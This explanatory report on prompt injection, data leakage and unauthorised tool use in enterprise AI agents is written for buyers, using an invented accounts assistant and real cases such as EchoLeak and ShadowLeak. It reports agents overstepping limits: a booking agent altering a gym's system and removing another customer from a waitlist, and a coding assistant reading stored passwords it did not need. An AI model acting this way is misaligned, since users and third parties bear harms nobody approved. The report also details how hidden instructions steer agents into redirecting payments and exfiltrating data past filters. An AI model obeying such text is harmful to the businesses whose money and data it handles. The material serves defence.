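# Prompt injection, data leakage and unauthorised tool use in AI systems: safeguards enterprises can require from providers

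## How an AI agent reads documents and uses tools, and who is responsible for each part

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. An attacker puts instructions where the model will read them, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority to give it any. When the attack was named in 2022, it usually led to an embarrassing chatbot reply. Enterprises have more to lose now because they connect models to email, document archives and payment systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the stakes have risen because a successful attack can now alter a company's internal systems or set off an action in the real world.

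A model with such connections usually works as an agent. Software runs the model in a loop, in which it can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (which determines the files and systems the agent can reach). An attacker who fools the model still has to act through the harness, tools and environment.

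### The accounts assistant

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts department uses an AI assistant to handle supplier invoices. The assistant reads suppliers' emails, looks up their contracts, sends email and schedules payments. The manufacturer bought it from an application vendor, the company that builds a product around a model. The vendor pays a model provider, the company that trains the model and runs it for others.

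| Tool | Data within reach | Permission | Who can write what comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | The accounts inbox | Read every message | Anyone who knows the address |
| Search contracts | All supplier contracts, with prices and bank details | Read every contract | Staff, and suppliers who drafted a contract |
| Send email | Anything already in front of the model | Write to any address | The mail system |
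| Schedule payment | The payment queue | Pay any account up to £20,000, with no human approval | The payment system |

The manufacturer is invented, but the permissions are plausible. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (Adithyan RK, 2026) describes development teams giving agents broad credentials because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. Least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its current task needs, would remove most of the entries in the third column.

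The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government cyber agencies from five countries, goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, organisations should not give this assistant a payment tool yet.

### One request, in order

A clerk asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from the steel supplier if it matches the contract.

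1. The vendor's software starts filling the context window, which is all the text and images a model is given at one moment, whoever wrote them. First comes the system prompt: the vendor's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. Descriptions of the four tools go in too. In OpenAI's models they become part of the system message and use up some of the available space, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers.
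2. The software adds the clerk's request.
3. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool ("read email") and supplies its arguments (the supplier's name). Ordinary software runs the search and copies the supplier's email into the context window.
4. A second tool call brings in the contract. Finding documents and copying the relevant passages into the context window is called retrieval. Some products retrieve before the model has produced anything, by searching the company's files with the user's question. Either way, the model ends up with text that the user did not write.
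5. The model outputs a third tool call: schedule a payment, with a payee, an amount and a date.
6. The payment software carries out the request or refuses it, and the result goes back into the context window.
7. The model writes a reply to the clerk with no further tool call, and the loop ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." This is the most useful fact in the sequence for a buyer because it means that, between steps 5 and 6, the vendor's code can compare the payee with the supplier's record, hold the payment for approval or discard the request.

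Checking the format of a tool call is not enough. OpenAI's strict mode makes tool calls match the developer's format, but a payment to a thief's account can also match it, because it has a payee, an amount and a date just as a legitimate payment does.

A vendor cannot always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic can run web search, web page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the model may search and read several times before the vendor's software receives anything. The response lists what ran and what came back, usually after the fact. A vendor that wants to inspect each step beforehand has to run its own version of the tool.

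After each tool call, as in step 4, the vendor's software resends the earlier messages to the model, along with the model's last output and the new result. The supplier's email is therefore still in the context window at step 5, when the model fills in the payee.

### One sequence of tokens

A chat window shows separate speakers, but the model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Hugging Face, a company that distributes openly available models, documents the conversion in *Chat templates*. A program holds the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant). A template then joins the messages into one sequence and inserts special tokens to mark where each role's text begins or ends.

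Those markers are a convention the model learns in training, and the system prompt has no separate channel. Hugging Face compares two chat models trained from the same base model that use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

By step 5, the accounts assistant is working from a single sequence of text with contributions from the vendor, the clerk, the supplier and lawyers. The email is untrusted content, meaning anything in the context window that an outsider could have written or altered. The contract may be too, if the supplier drafted it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that a model has no built-in distinction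 between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Training can teach a model to favour some parts of the sequence over others, but this is only a tendency, so software cannot treat it as a guarantee.

### Connecting the tools

The vendor could write its own connections to the mail server, the contract archive and the payment system, but vendors increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created MCP and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The application that connects to it, here the accounts assistant, is called the host.

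In July, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated builds probably account for much of that total, so it is a poor guide to how many companies use the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a more concrete figure of more than 950 servers in the directory from which Claude's users choose connections.

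In the July version, each request now carries the tool's name outside the message body, so a company's network gateway can allow or block "schedule payment" without parsing the body. The July version also lets a tool request more input, such as the user's confirmation, before it carries out a call. The payment system could use this to make the clerk confirm the payee.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lists principles such as obtaining the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but the protocol cannot enforce them. Its chapter on tools states that there "should" always be a human able to deny a tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so this safeguard is recommended but not required. A vendor's statement that its product supports MCP therefore shows the manufacturer how the parts connect, but not whether anyone approves a payment.

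The specification also warns against trusting tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server. These descriptions go into the context window, so whoever writes them controls part of the model's input.

### Injection and jailbreaking

People use "prompt injection" loosely, so a buyer who asks about it can easily get an answer about the wrong attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the system, such as a clerk who words a request so that the assistant disregards the vendor's rule on duplicate invoices. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places malicious text in content the model reads while working, such as a document, web page or tool output, without using the system themselves. A supplier, or somebody posing as one, can do this just by sending an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's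 screening software approves it.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the safety rules its provider trained into it, for example by producing dangerous instructions it would normally refuse to give. Usually the user wants the rule broken. An attacker can combine jailbreaking with injection, but good resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other. For example, the accounts assistant forwards emails and schedules payments as part of its ordinary work, so no safety rule forbids either action, and an injected instruction to do one of them may not look like anything a model should refuse.

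### What can go wrong, with or without an attacker

A hijacked task looks like the mildest harm. The assistant does the attacker's task instead of the clerk's, or distorts the clerk's task. For example, it might report that an inflated invoice matches the contract. The clerk then believes something false, even though no data has leaked and no tool has done anything unusual.

Leaked data is a separate harm. The assistant might send one supplier's prices to another, or to a stranger. When an attacker gets confidential data moved to a place where they can read it, the leak is called exfiltration. An unauthorised action, such as a payment that nobody with authority approved, is a third harm. One attack can cause all three, as when an injected instruction hijacks the task, collects bank details from the contracts and schedules a transfer. They still need separate names because a control that stops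 one may not stop the others, as when a block on outgoing email leaves the assistant able to make payments.

Leaks and unauthorised actions also happen without an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that a malfunctioning tool can leak data without anyone noticing. The assistant could also attach the wrong contract to a reply.

An AI agent can take unauthorised actions to complete a task even when no injected text is involved. On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The agent altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved these actions, and the agent could not undo them.

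A perfect detector of malicious text would have let that request through because it was innocent, but limits on what the agent could change would have stopped it. An enterprise that asks its suppliers only about prompt injection overlooks this part of the risk.

### Who controls what

Four parties have a hand in the accounts assistant, and each can change things that the others cannot.

| Party | What it controls | What the manufacturer can ask it for |
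|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training, filters on its own service, tools it runs on its own servers | Test results for the model, and what it stores |
| Application vendor | The system prompt, what enters the context window, which tools exist, checks before a tool call runs | The design of those checks, tests of the whole product, logs |
| Tool operator (mail, contracts, payments) | What each tool will do when called, how narrow a permission can be, what it returns | Narrow permissions, confirmation steps, its own records |
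| Customer (the manufacturer) | Which tools and data it connects, who may use them, which actions need approval | Nothing: these are its own decisions |

A promise about one part of the system is worth little unless the party making it controls that part. The model provider has never seen the manufacturer's list of approved suppliers, so it cannot sensibly promise that no payment will go to a stranger. The payment operator can promise something close to that, because it can refuse any payee not on the list, whatever the model outputs. But it has no influence over how easily the model is fooled.

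Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both say that security is everybody's job. Model providers have an interest in saying so, but the technical point is sound, and the government agencies, which sell no models, also divide their advice among developers, vendors and operators. One of the agencies' scenarios shows why the tool operator belongs in the table. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

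David C assigns more of the responsibility to the application vendor. He defines prompt injection as developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content and then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. On that view, the vendor of the accounts assistant cannot answer a complaint by blaming the model, because the vendor chose to put suppliers' emails and a payment tool into the same loop and chose which arguments the model fills in. OpenAI advises developers to have code supply any value the application already has, and a regular supplier's bank account is one such value.

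Customers can easily underestimate their share of the responsibility. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps choose whether each action always runs, waits for approval or never runs. Administrators can now authorise an MCP connection once for a whole organisation, and employees inherit it when they first log in. This is convenient, but it means one person's decision about a payment tool can affect every agent in the company.

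One company often fills several of these roles. Anthropic is both model provider and application vendor when it sells its own Claude products, and it also operates the tool when its servers run the web search. A customer can then question one company about all three roles. The manufacturer, however, has a contract with its vendor but not with the model provider, so it can get the provider's evidence only if the provider publishes it or the vendor passes it on.

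Providers most often report the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal within a given number of attempts. If testers send the accounts assistant 200 different malicious emails, once each, and six of them result in a payment to the testers' account, the rate is 3% at one attempt. The same model could score better or worse in a product with different tools and checks, so the manufacturer needs the vendor's figure for the assistant it is buying as well as the provider's figure for the model.

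## How instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs take effect

One of the six test emails that got the accounts assistant to pay the testers appears on the clerk's screen as an ordinary message from the steel supplier. It also contains text that the mail program does not display, written as an instruction to the assistant about which bank account to pay. The email does nothing while it sits in the inbox, and a virus scanner has nothing to flag because it contains only text.

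The attack begins when the clerk asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The assistant searches the inbox, and the vendor's software copies the email into the context window, including the hidden passage. Copying often strips out colours and font sizes, so the passage now looks like the rest of the text. The model then puts the testers' account number in the payee field. The payment software receives a well-formed request for less than £20,000 and pays it. The assistant tells the clerk that it has paid the invoice. The email stays in the inbox, so the assistant can find it again when it searches for the same supplier next month.

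The email could have done the same damage without an injected instruction. If it had falsely said that the supplier had changed banks, the assistant might have paid the new account, as a human clerk might. A filter that looks for instructions would have found none in that email. Ordinary code that compares the payee with the supplier's record would catch both versions.

### Why labels do not keep data and instructions apart

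The vendor's software labelled the email as tool output. Models learn to give tool output less authority than a user's request, but nothing forces them to do so.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects the markers that label text as user input, tool output or another role. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to infer the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then tested text that was written the way users write but marked as tool output. If the markers alone determined the result, the probes would have classed this text as tool output. In three of the models, the probes gave it a 79% to 88% probability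 of being user text and only a 9% to 18% probability of being tool output.

The way a text is written therefore mattered more than its label, and an attacker controls how a text is written. Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probes showed the least confusion about the source, and 70% of the time when they showed the most. That is only a correlation, but the researchers measured the confusion before the model had produced any output. In a related test, they reworded the injected text to remove its imitated style while keeping its argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is better evidence that style is a cause.

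These results affect how a buyer should interpret a good test score. A model may resist a malicious email because it has identified the text as coming from outside, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Recognising familiar attacks does not help against one with unfamiliar wording, and Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly depend on it. The models they attacked, up to OpenAI's GPT-5 family, are no longer the newest, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to today's products.

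### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. SQL is a language in which software sends commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The website sends the database a command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them, and the database never treats that text as a command.

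David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a developer can keep them apart, but a language model has no separate place for data such as a supplier's email. David C regards marking the email as data, or training models to favour instructions over it, as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

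David C prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The accounts assistant fits this description because it can schedule a payment and a stranger cannot. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call. If the business could not survive that, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

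This argument concerns only the model itself. Developers can still surround it with software that limits what it can do if an injection succeeds, and David C recommends that they do so. The worry is that they will do it late, as happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few were protected, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

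Two weeks after David C's article, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about its own AI-powered web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and states that it "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." The post describes a failure that OpenAI's automated attack program found by placing a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI has since retrained the model against attacks of this kind.

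Google's security team has a similar view. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that a company cannot solve this problem once and then stop working on it. Companies that sell agents have a reason to lower expectations, because customers who think the problem is insoluble may be slower to blame the vendor. The National Cyber Security Centre doesn't sell agents, so its agreement carries more weight. All three are forecasts, and nobody has proved that a future model could not separate data from instructions. For now, buyers should be suspicious of any product whose vendor claims it will "stop" prompt injection, as David C also advises.

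### From the user's text to everyone else's

When prompt injection got its name in 2022, the attacker was usually the user, tampering with their own conversation, so the damage was limited.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker could be someone other than the user. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat search assistant, code-completion tools and test applications they had built with GPT-4. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, the assistant could read the open page, and the researchers found that text on the page could steer it even when the user could not see the text.

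Greshake and colleagues listed what an attacker might want to achieve, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and stopping a service from working. Their list also includes a worm, in which an email assistant reads a malicious message and sends copies to other people, whose assistants do the same. An attacker might not have to plan the details, because models could sometimes work out the steps from a stated goal. Greshake and colleagues gave examples but did not measure success rates, so their paper showed that these attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

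### Where the text gets in

Anything that reaches the context window can contain an injected instruction. For a browser agent, OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page as possible sources. Agents with other tools have additional entry points.

| Entry point | Who can write there | How long the text stays |
|---|---|---|
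| Retrieved files | Staff, and outsiders whose documents the company keeps | Until someone deletes the file and its copy in the search index |
| Email and calendar | Anyone who knows the address | Until someone deletes the message or event |
| Web pages | The site's owner, advertisers, people who post there | Often a year or more |
| Code repositories | Contributors, and the authors of any code they import | Until someone removes it, and longer in other people's copies |
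| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool | As long as the tool stays connected |
| Tool outputs | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool passes on | Until the task ends, unless the software saves it |
| Images | Whoever made or edited the image | As long as the page, file or email that contains it |
| Stored memory | The model, which may copy from anything it reads | Across tasks, until someone clears it |

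**Retrieved files.** The manufacturer's contract archive contains documents that suppliers drafted, but companies tend to trust their own archives. An injected instruction could remain there unread for years until the system retrieves the file to answer a clerk's question. Shared documents are just as exposed. Fortune (2025) reported that, soon after OpenAI launched its browser, several researchers manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc.

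**Email and calendar.** Email lets an attacker choose whom to target and when. Calendar invitations can require even less cooperation from the victim. *Notes from Underground*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, shows a malicious invitation that appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim had accepted it. If the victim then asks an assistant to summarise the week, the assistant reads the invitation.

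Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of an October 2025 archive of the public web for prompt injections. Site operators had written 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that sites hosted for others, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other users' posts. Of the copies they found of the affected pages from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection.

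A web reference can also come under someone else's control. Some sites publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI systems around their documentation. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code inside corporate networks* (2026), researchers found 120 domains whose llms.txt files contained references that nobody had claimed. A criminal who claimed one of these references could supply malware to any agent that followed the file, even though the site's owner had written it in good faith.

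**Code repositories.** A coding agent reads source files, documentation and comments, often written by people its user has never met. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on injection flaws in AI tools. By the middle of the month, *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) listed ten affected products, most of them for programmers, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

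**Tool descriptions** are easy to overlook because users rarely see them. A poisoned description contains an attacker's instructions alongside, or in place of, an accurate account of what the tool does. It enters the context window before the clerk types anything, and it can influence tasks that never use the tool. If the manufacturer connects a currency converter from an unknown supplier, the converter's description could interfere with a payment even if nobody converts any currency. The operator of a remote tool can also change the description later, so checking it only when the tool is first connected is not enough.

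Sometimes the whole tool is malicious. This is worse for the company that installs it than a misleading description, because the tool's own code may do the damage without having to fool the model. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET has seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

A tool that works correctly can still return malicious text. The mail server, for example, is working as intended when it returns the attacker's email. Even the payment system's confirmations may contain untrusted content if they repeat an invoice reference that the supplier typed.

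Many models can read words in a picture, so a filter that examines only text will miss instructions placed there. Greshake and colleagues built an example of this attack in 2023. Proofpoint has since found criminals trying a related approach in web advertisements by putting instructions in an image's written description, which visitors do not normally see.

**Stored memory.** Some assistants save notes for use in later conversations. If an injected instruction gets the model to save it as a note, it remains after the original email is deleted and reappears in later tasks, where it looks like part of the assistant's own records. Greshake and colleagues also warned about memory shared by several applications, since an instruction saved by one could affect the others. To clean up after an attack, customers therefore need to be able to see and delete what the assistant has stored.

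### What people have found outside the laboratory

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month but leaves out most social media. Google first searched for common injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and finally had people review the results. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

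Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. A small number were meant to steal data, and others contained commands to delete a user's files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. It also did not test whether any of the injections worked, although it thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed.

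Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the same archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. This count is a minimum because they too searched for known phrases. Two further sources brought their total to 15,387 injections, which they sorted by purpose, sometimes placing one injection in several groups.

The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential data. On this evidence, most people who put injections on public websites object to AI companies' crawlers or want to promote something, and few are trying to obtain an enterprise's confidential data.

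The security company Forcepoint published a more alarming report in the same week as Google's. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections on live sites. One gives an agent complete directions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another steers it towards a donation link. A third contains a command to delete files. A fourth is a request for a secret key, but it also mentions a "flag", which is what players hunt for in hacking contests, so it may be part of a puzzle. Several of the others are only meant to gain traffic or credit for the site's author.

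Sewani takes the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. The larger study makes that doubtful. It also found heavy repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all injections, but the two most common are requests for random numbers and a story. That looks more like people copying a joke or a protest than a criminal toolkit. Sewani writes that attackers are already using the technique as a weapon, but identifies no victim and no agent that obeyed any of the ten injections. Forcepoint also sells protection against such injections.

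Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 injections from real websites by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each page was presented in four formats, and the model followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of the runs where they received the page as plain text. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for the page's original HTML, probably because the HTML shows which passages the author has hidden. Some of that difference arises because a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the pages were too long for the model. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

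The test covered only summarisation. The models had no tools, so following an injected instruction might mean writing the summary in German, but it could not move money or data. Most of the injections were also crude, and a criminal targeting a particular company's payments would presumably put in more effort.

Some criminals appear to be starting to hide instructions for AI systems in web pages. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported web-based injections. One was on a scam page and was meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

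The same month, Proofpoint described tools sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injected instructions. One sample PDF passed a check by many antivirus products because its only malicious content was text. Proofpoint was unsure whether an agent would read that text, given where the criminals had put it. It calls the methods experimental and suspects that most criminals still prefer to deceive people because that works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also notes that Proofpoint had not established that the methods were widely used.

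Researchers have shown that attacks can work against real products, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Google, Khodayari and colleagues, Sewani and Proofpoint all report attempts or preparations, but none identifies a company that lost money or data. Their evidence cannot show that such losses are rare, because a search of public web pages does not cover the private inboxes and contract archives where the accounts assistant gets most of its text.

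## How sensitive information leaves the system

The accounts assistant can leak a supplier's prices only if it can access them and there is a way for them to leave the system. It can access everything in its context window and everything its tools can fetch, which here means the whole accounts inbox and every contract. Access and a way out are enough for an accidental leak, but a deliberate attack also needs untrusted content to carry the instruction. Security writers call the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta", and some designers build systems that keep them apart.

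### The ways out

Taking away the "send email" tool would close the most obvious way out and leave several others.

| Way out | How the accounts assistant could leak a supplier's prices | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | The image's web address contains the prices | Nothing: the clerk's browser loads the image automatically |
| Link in a reply | The link's address contains the prices | The clerk clicks on it |
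| Tool arguments | The assistant puts the prices in the reference field of a payment | The payment goes through |
| Outgoing message | The assistant emails the contract to a stranger | Nothing |
| Search query | The assistant searches the web for a sentence from the contract | Nothing: the search company receives the sentence |
| File in a shared place | The assistant saves a price comparison in a folder that suppliers can open | A supplier opens the file |
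| Answer to the wrong person | The assistant answers a warehouse worker's question from a confidential contract | Nothing |

The image route only requires the clerk to view the reply. A web address can hold extra text after the name of the site. When the browser requests the image, whoever runs the server can read the full address in the server's records. If the model has written the supplier's prices into the address, the prices leave the system before the clerk finishes reading.

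Microsoft (2025) lists images, links and tool calls among the routes that researchers have demonstrated for extracting data. It also describes a much slower route, in which an outsider can learn one yes-or-no fact just by observing whether the assistant called a tool. A vendor can therefore say which routes it has closed, but it can't credibly promise that it has closed them all.

Sensitive data can leave from the provider's servers without crossing the customer's own network. In 2025 the security company Radware found a flaw, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A malicious email could make the agent search the inbox and send what it found to an outside site. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the customer's browser and device monitoring could miss it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise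 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Radware reported that the attack worked every time in its controlled tests. The Record reported that Radware told OpenAI in June and that OpenAI said by early August it had fixed the flaw.

Another security company, Check Point, has since found more hidden routes out of ChatGPT. One could leak messages and uploaded files without the user noticing. OpenAI fixed it on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Another let data pass between customers' accounts through a shared internal service, according to OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026). A customer that monitors only its own network will miss much of what an agent does on the provider's servers.

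### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings that June. EchoLeak is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

The attack began with an email from outside the company. It had no attachment or malware, and anyone could have sent it. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the email passed as an ordinary message to an employee.

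The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a work question. Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential documents. Once it did, anything in the context window could leak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists the chat history, the retrieved files and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

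Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave through its answer. The injected instruction made Copilot include in its answer an image whose address contained the confidential data. Microsoft removed outside links from answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. It also limited the sites from which the browser could load images, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted this service, which then sent the data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

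Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. They could have done little beforehand, because Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, so their safety depended on how quickly Microsoft acted. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months in all. Aim's co-founder called that very slow for a flaw of this sort and attributed the delay partly to Microsoft having to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

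The known changes to Copilot address both what enters it and how data leaves it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of no customers who had been affected. Customers largely have to rely on Microsoft's statement. The injected text also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so an employee would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5.

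Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from a product in real use, although only researchers are known to have carried it out. In a table of which safeguards would have stopped each step, they list tighter limits on where images can load from and human review of external content as measures that would each have prevented the leak. Labelling the email as untrusted would not have been enough. The table is only a guide, because they worked from published accounts and ran no experiments. In it, they rate a default of using only internal sources as unable to stop the click-free leak, but in their text they write that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since an email that Copilot does not retrieve cannot influence its answer.

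### An approved destination can still serve an attacker

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for everyday office work. Two days after Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how it could leak a user's documents. PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI products that companies buy.

In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a document found online and asked for an analysis. The document contained a hidden instruction. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could reach very few internet addresses. One of these was Anthropic's API, which other software uses to access Anthropic's services, including file storage. The hidden instruction supplied credentials for the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded one of the user's files to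 that account without Cowork asking anyone for approval. The file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. It got a similar leak in a different scenario from Opus 4.5, which is more resistant to injection, but gave no success rate for either model. PromptArmor also wrote that Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it.

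Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic was preparing changes to the virtual machine. According to InfoQ (2026), requests now pass through a checkpoint that accepts only that machine's own session token, so credentials for another user's account no longer work. The old check verified only which company would receive the file, while the new one also verifies whose account will receive it.

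More broadly, Anthropic has concluded, according to Forkast, that every function an agent can reach through an approved domain is open to attack. EchoLeak is another example, because the Teams service was on an approved domain and would forward requests to any address. If the manufacturer lets its assistant contact a cloud storage company, it may also have approved the folders of that company's other customers, including an attacker's. The manufacturer should ask the vendor to restrict which account the assistant can use and which operations it can perform, as well as which addresses it can contact.

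### Leaks without an attacker

Suppose a director at the manufacturer once saved a salary review in a folder that all staff can open, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. If the clerk asks an innocent question about staff costs, an assistant that searches every file the clerk may open could find the review and quote it in its answer. The clerk would then learn everyone's salary, even with the software working as intended.

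The problem is worse if the assistant searches with its own account and that account can read everything. Anyone who can ask it a question can then, in effect, read every file. The accounts assistant has permission to read every contract, which creates this risk unless the vendor's software also checks who is asking.

Agents can also seek out information they do not need. In November 2026, *I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read the computer's stored variables, where programs often keep passwords, and exposed live passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

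If the model runs on a provider's servers, a password that enters the context window has already left the company's computers, even if the assistant never repeats it. The company should change the password, whatever the provider's rules on keeping data.

In a survey by the security company BlackFog, 47% of security leaders said that an AI tool had exposed sensitive data at their organisation. Coker (2026) adds in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure* that 77% of those incidents involved a tool the company had approved. These figures don't separate agents that leaked data from employees who typed something confidential into a chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. A more useful finding for a buyer is that only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so the rest would struggle to work out what they had lost.

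### Reducing what is within reach

Permission-aware retrieval limits the assistant's search to files that the person asking is allowed to open. The search software removes all other files before their text enters the context window, because a model may reveal confidential text in its context window even when instructed to keep it private. For example, if a warehouse worker without access to the contract archive asks about steel prices, the assistant cannot use the archive to answer.

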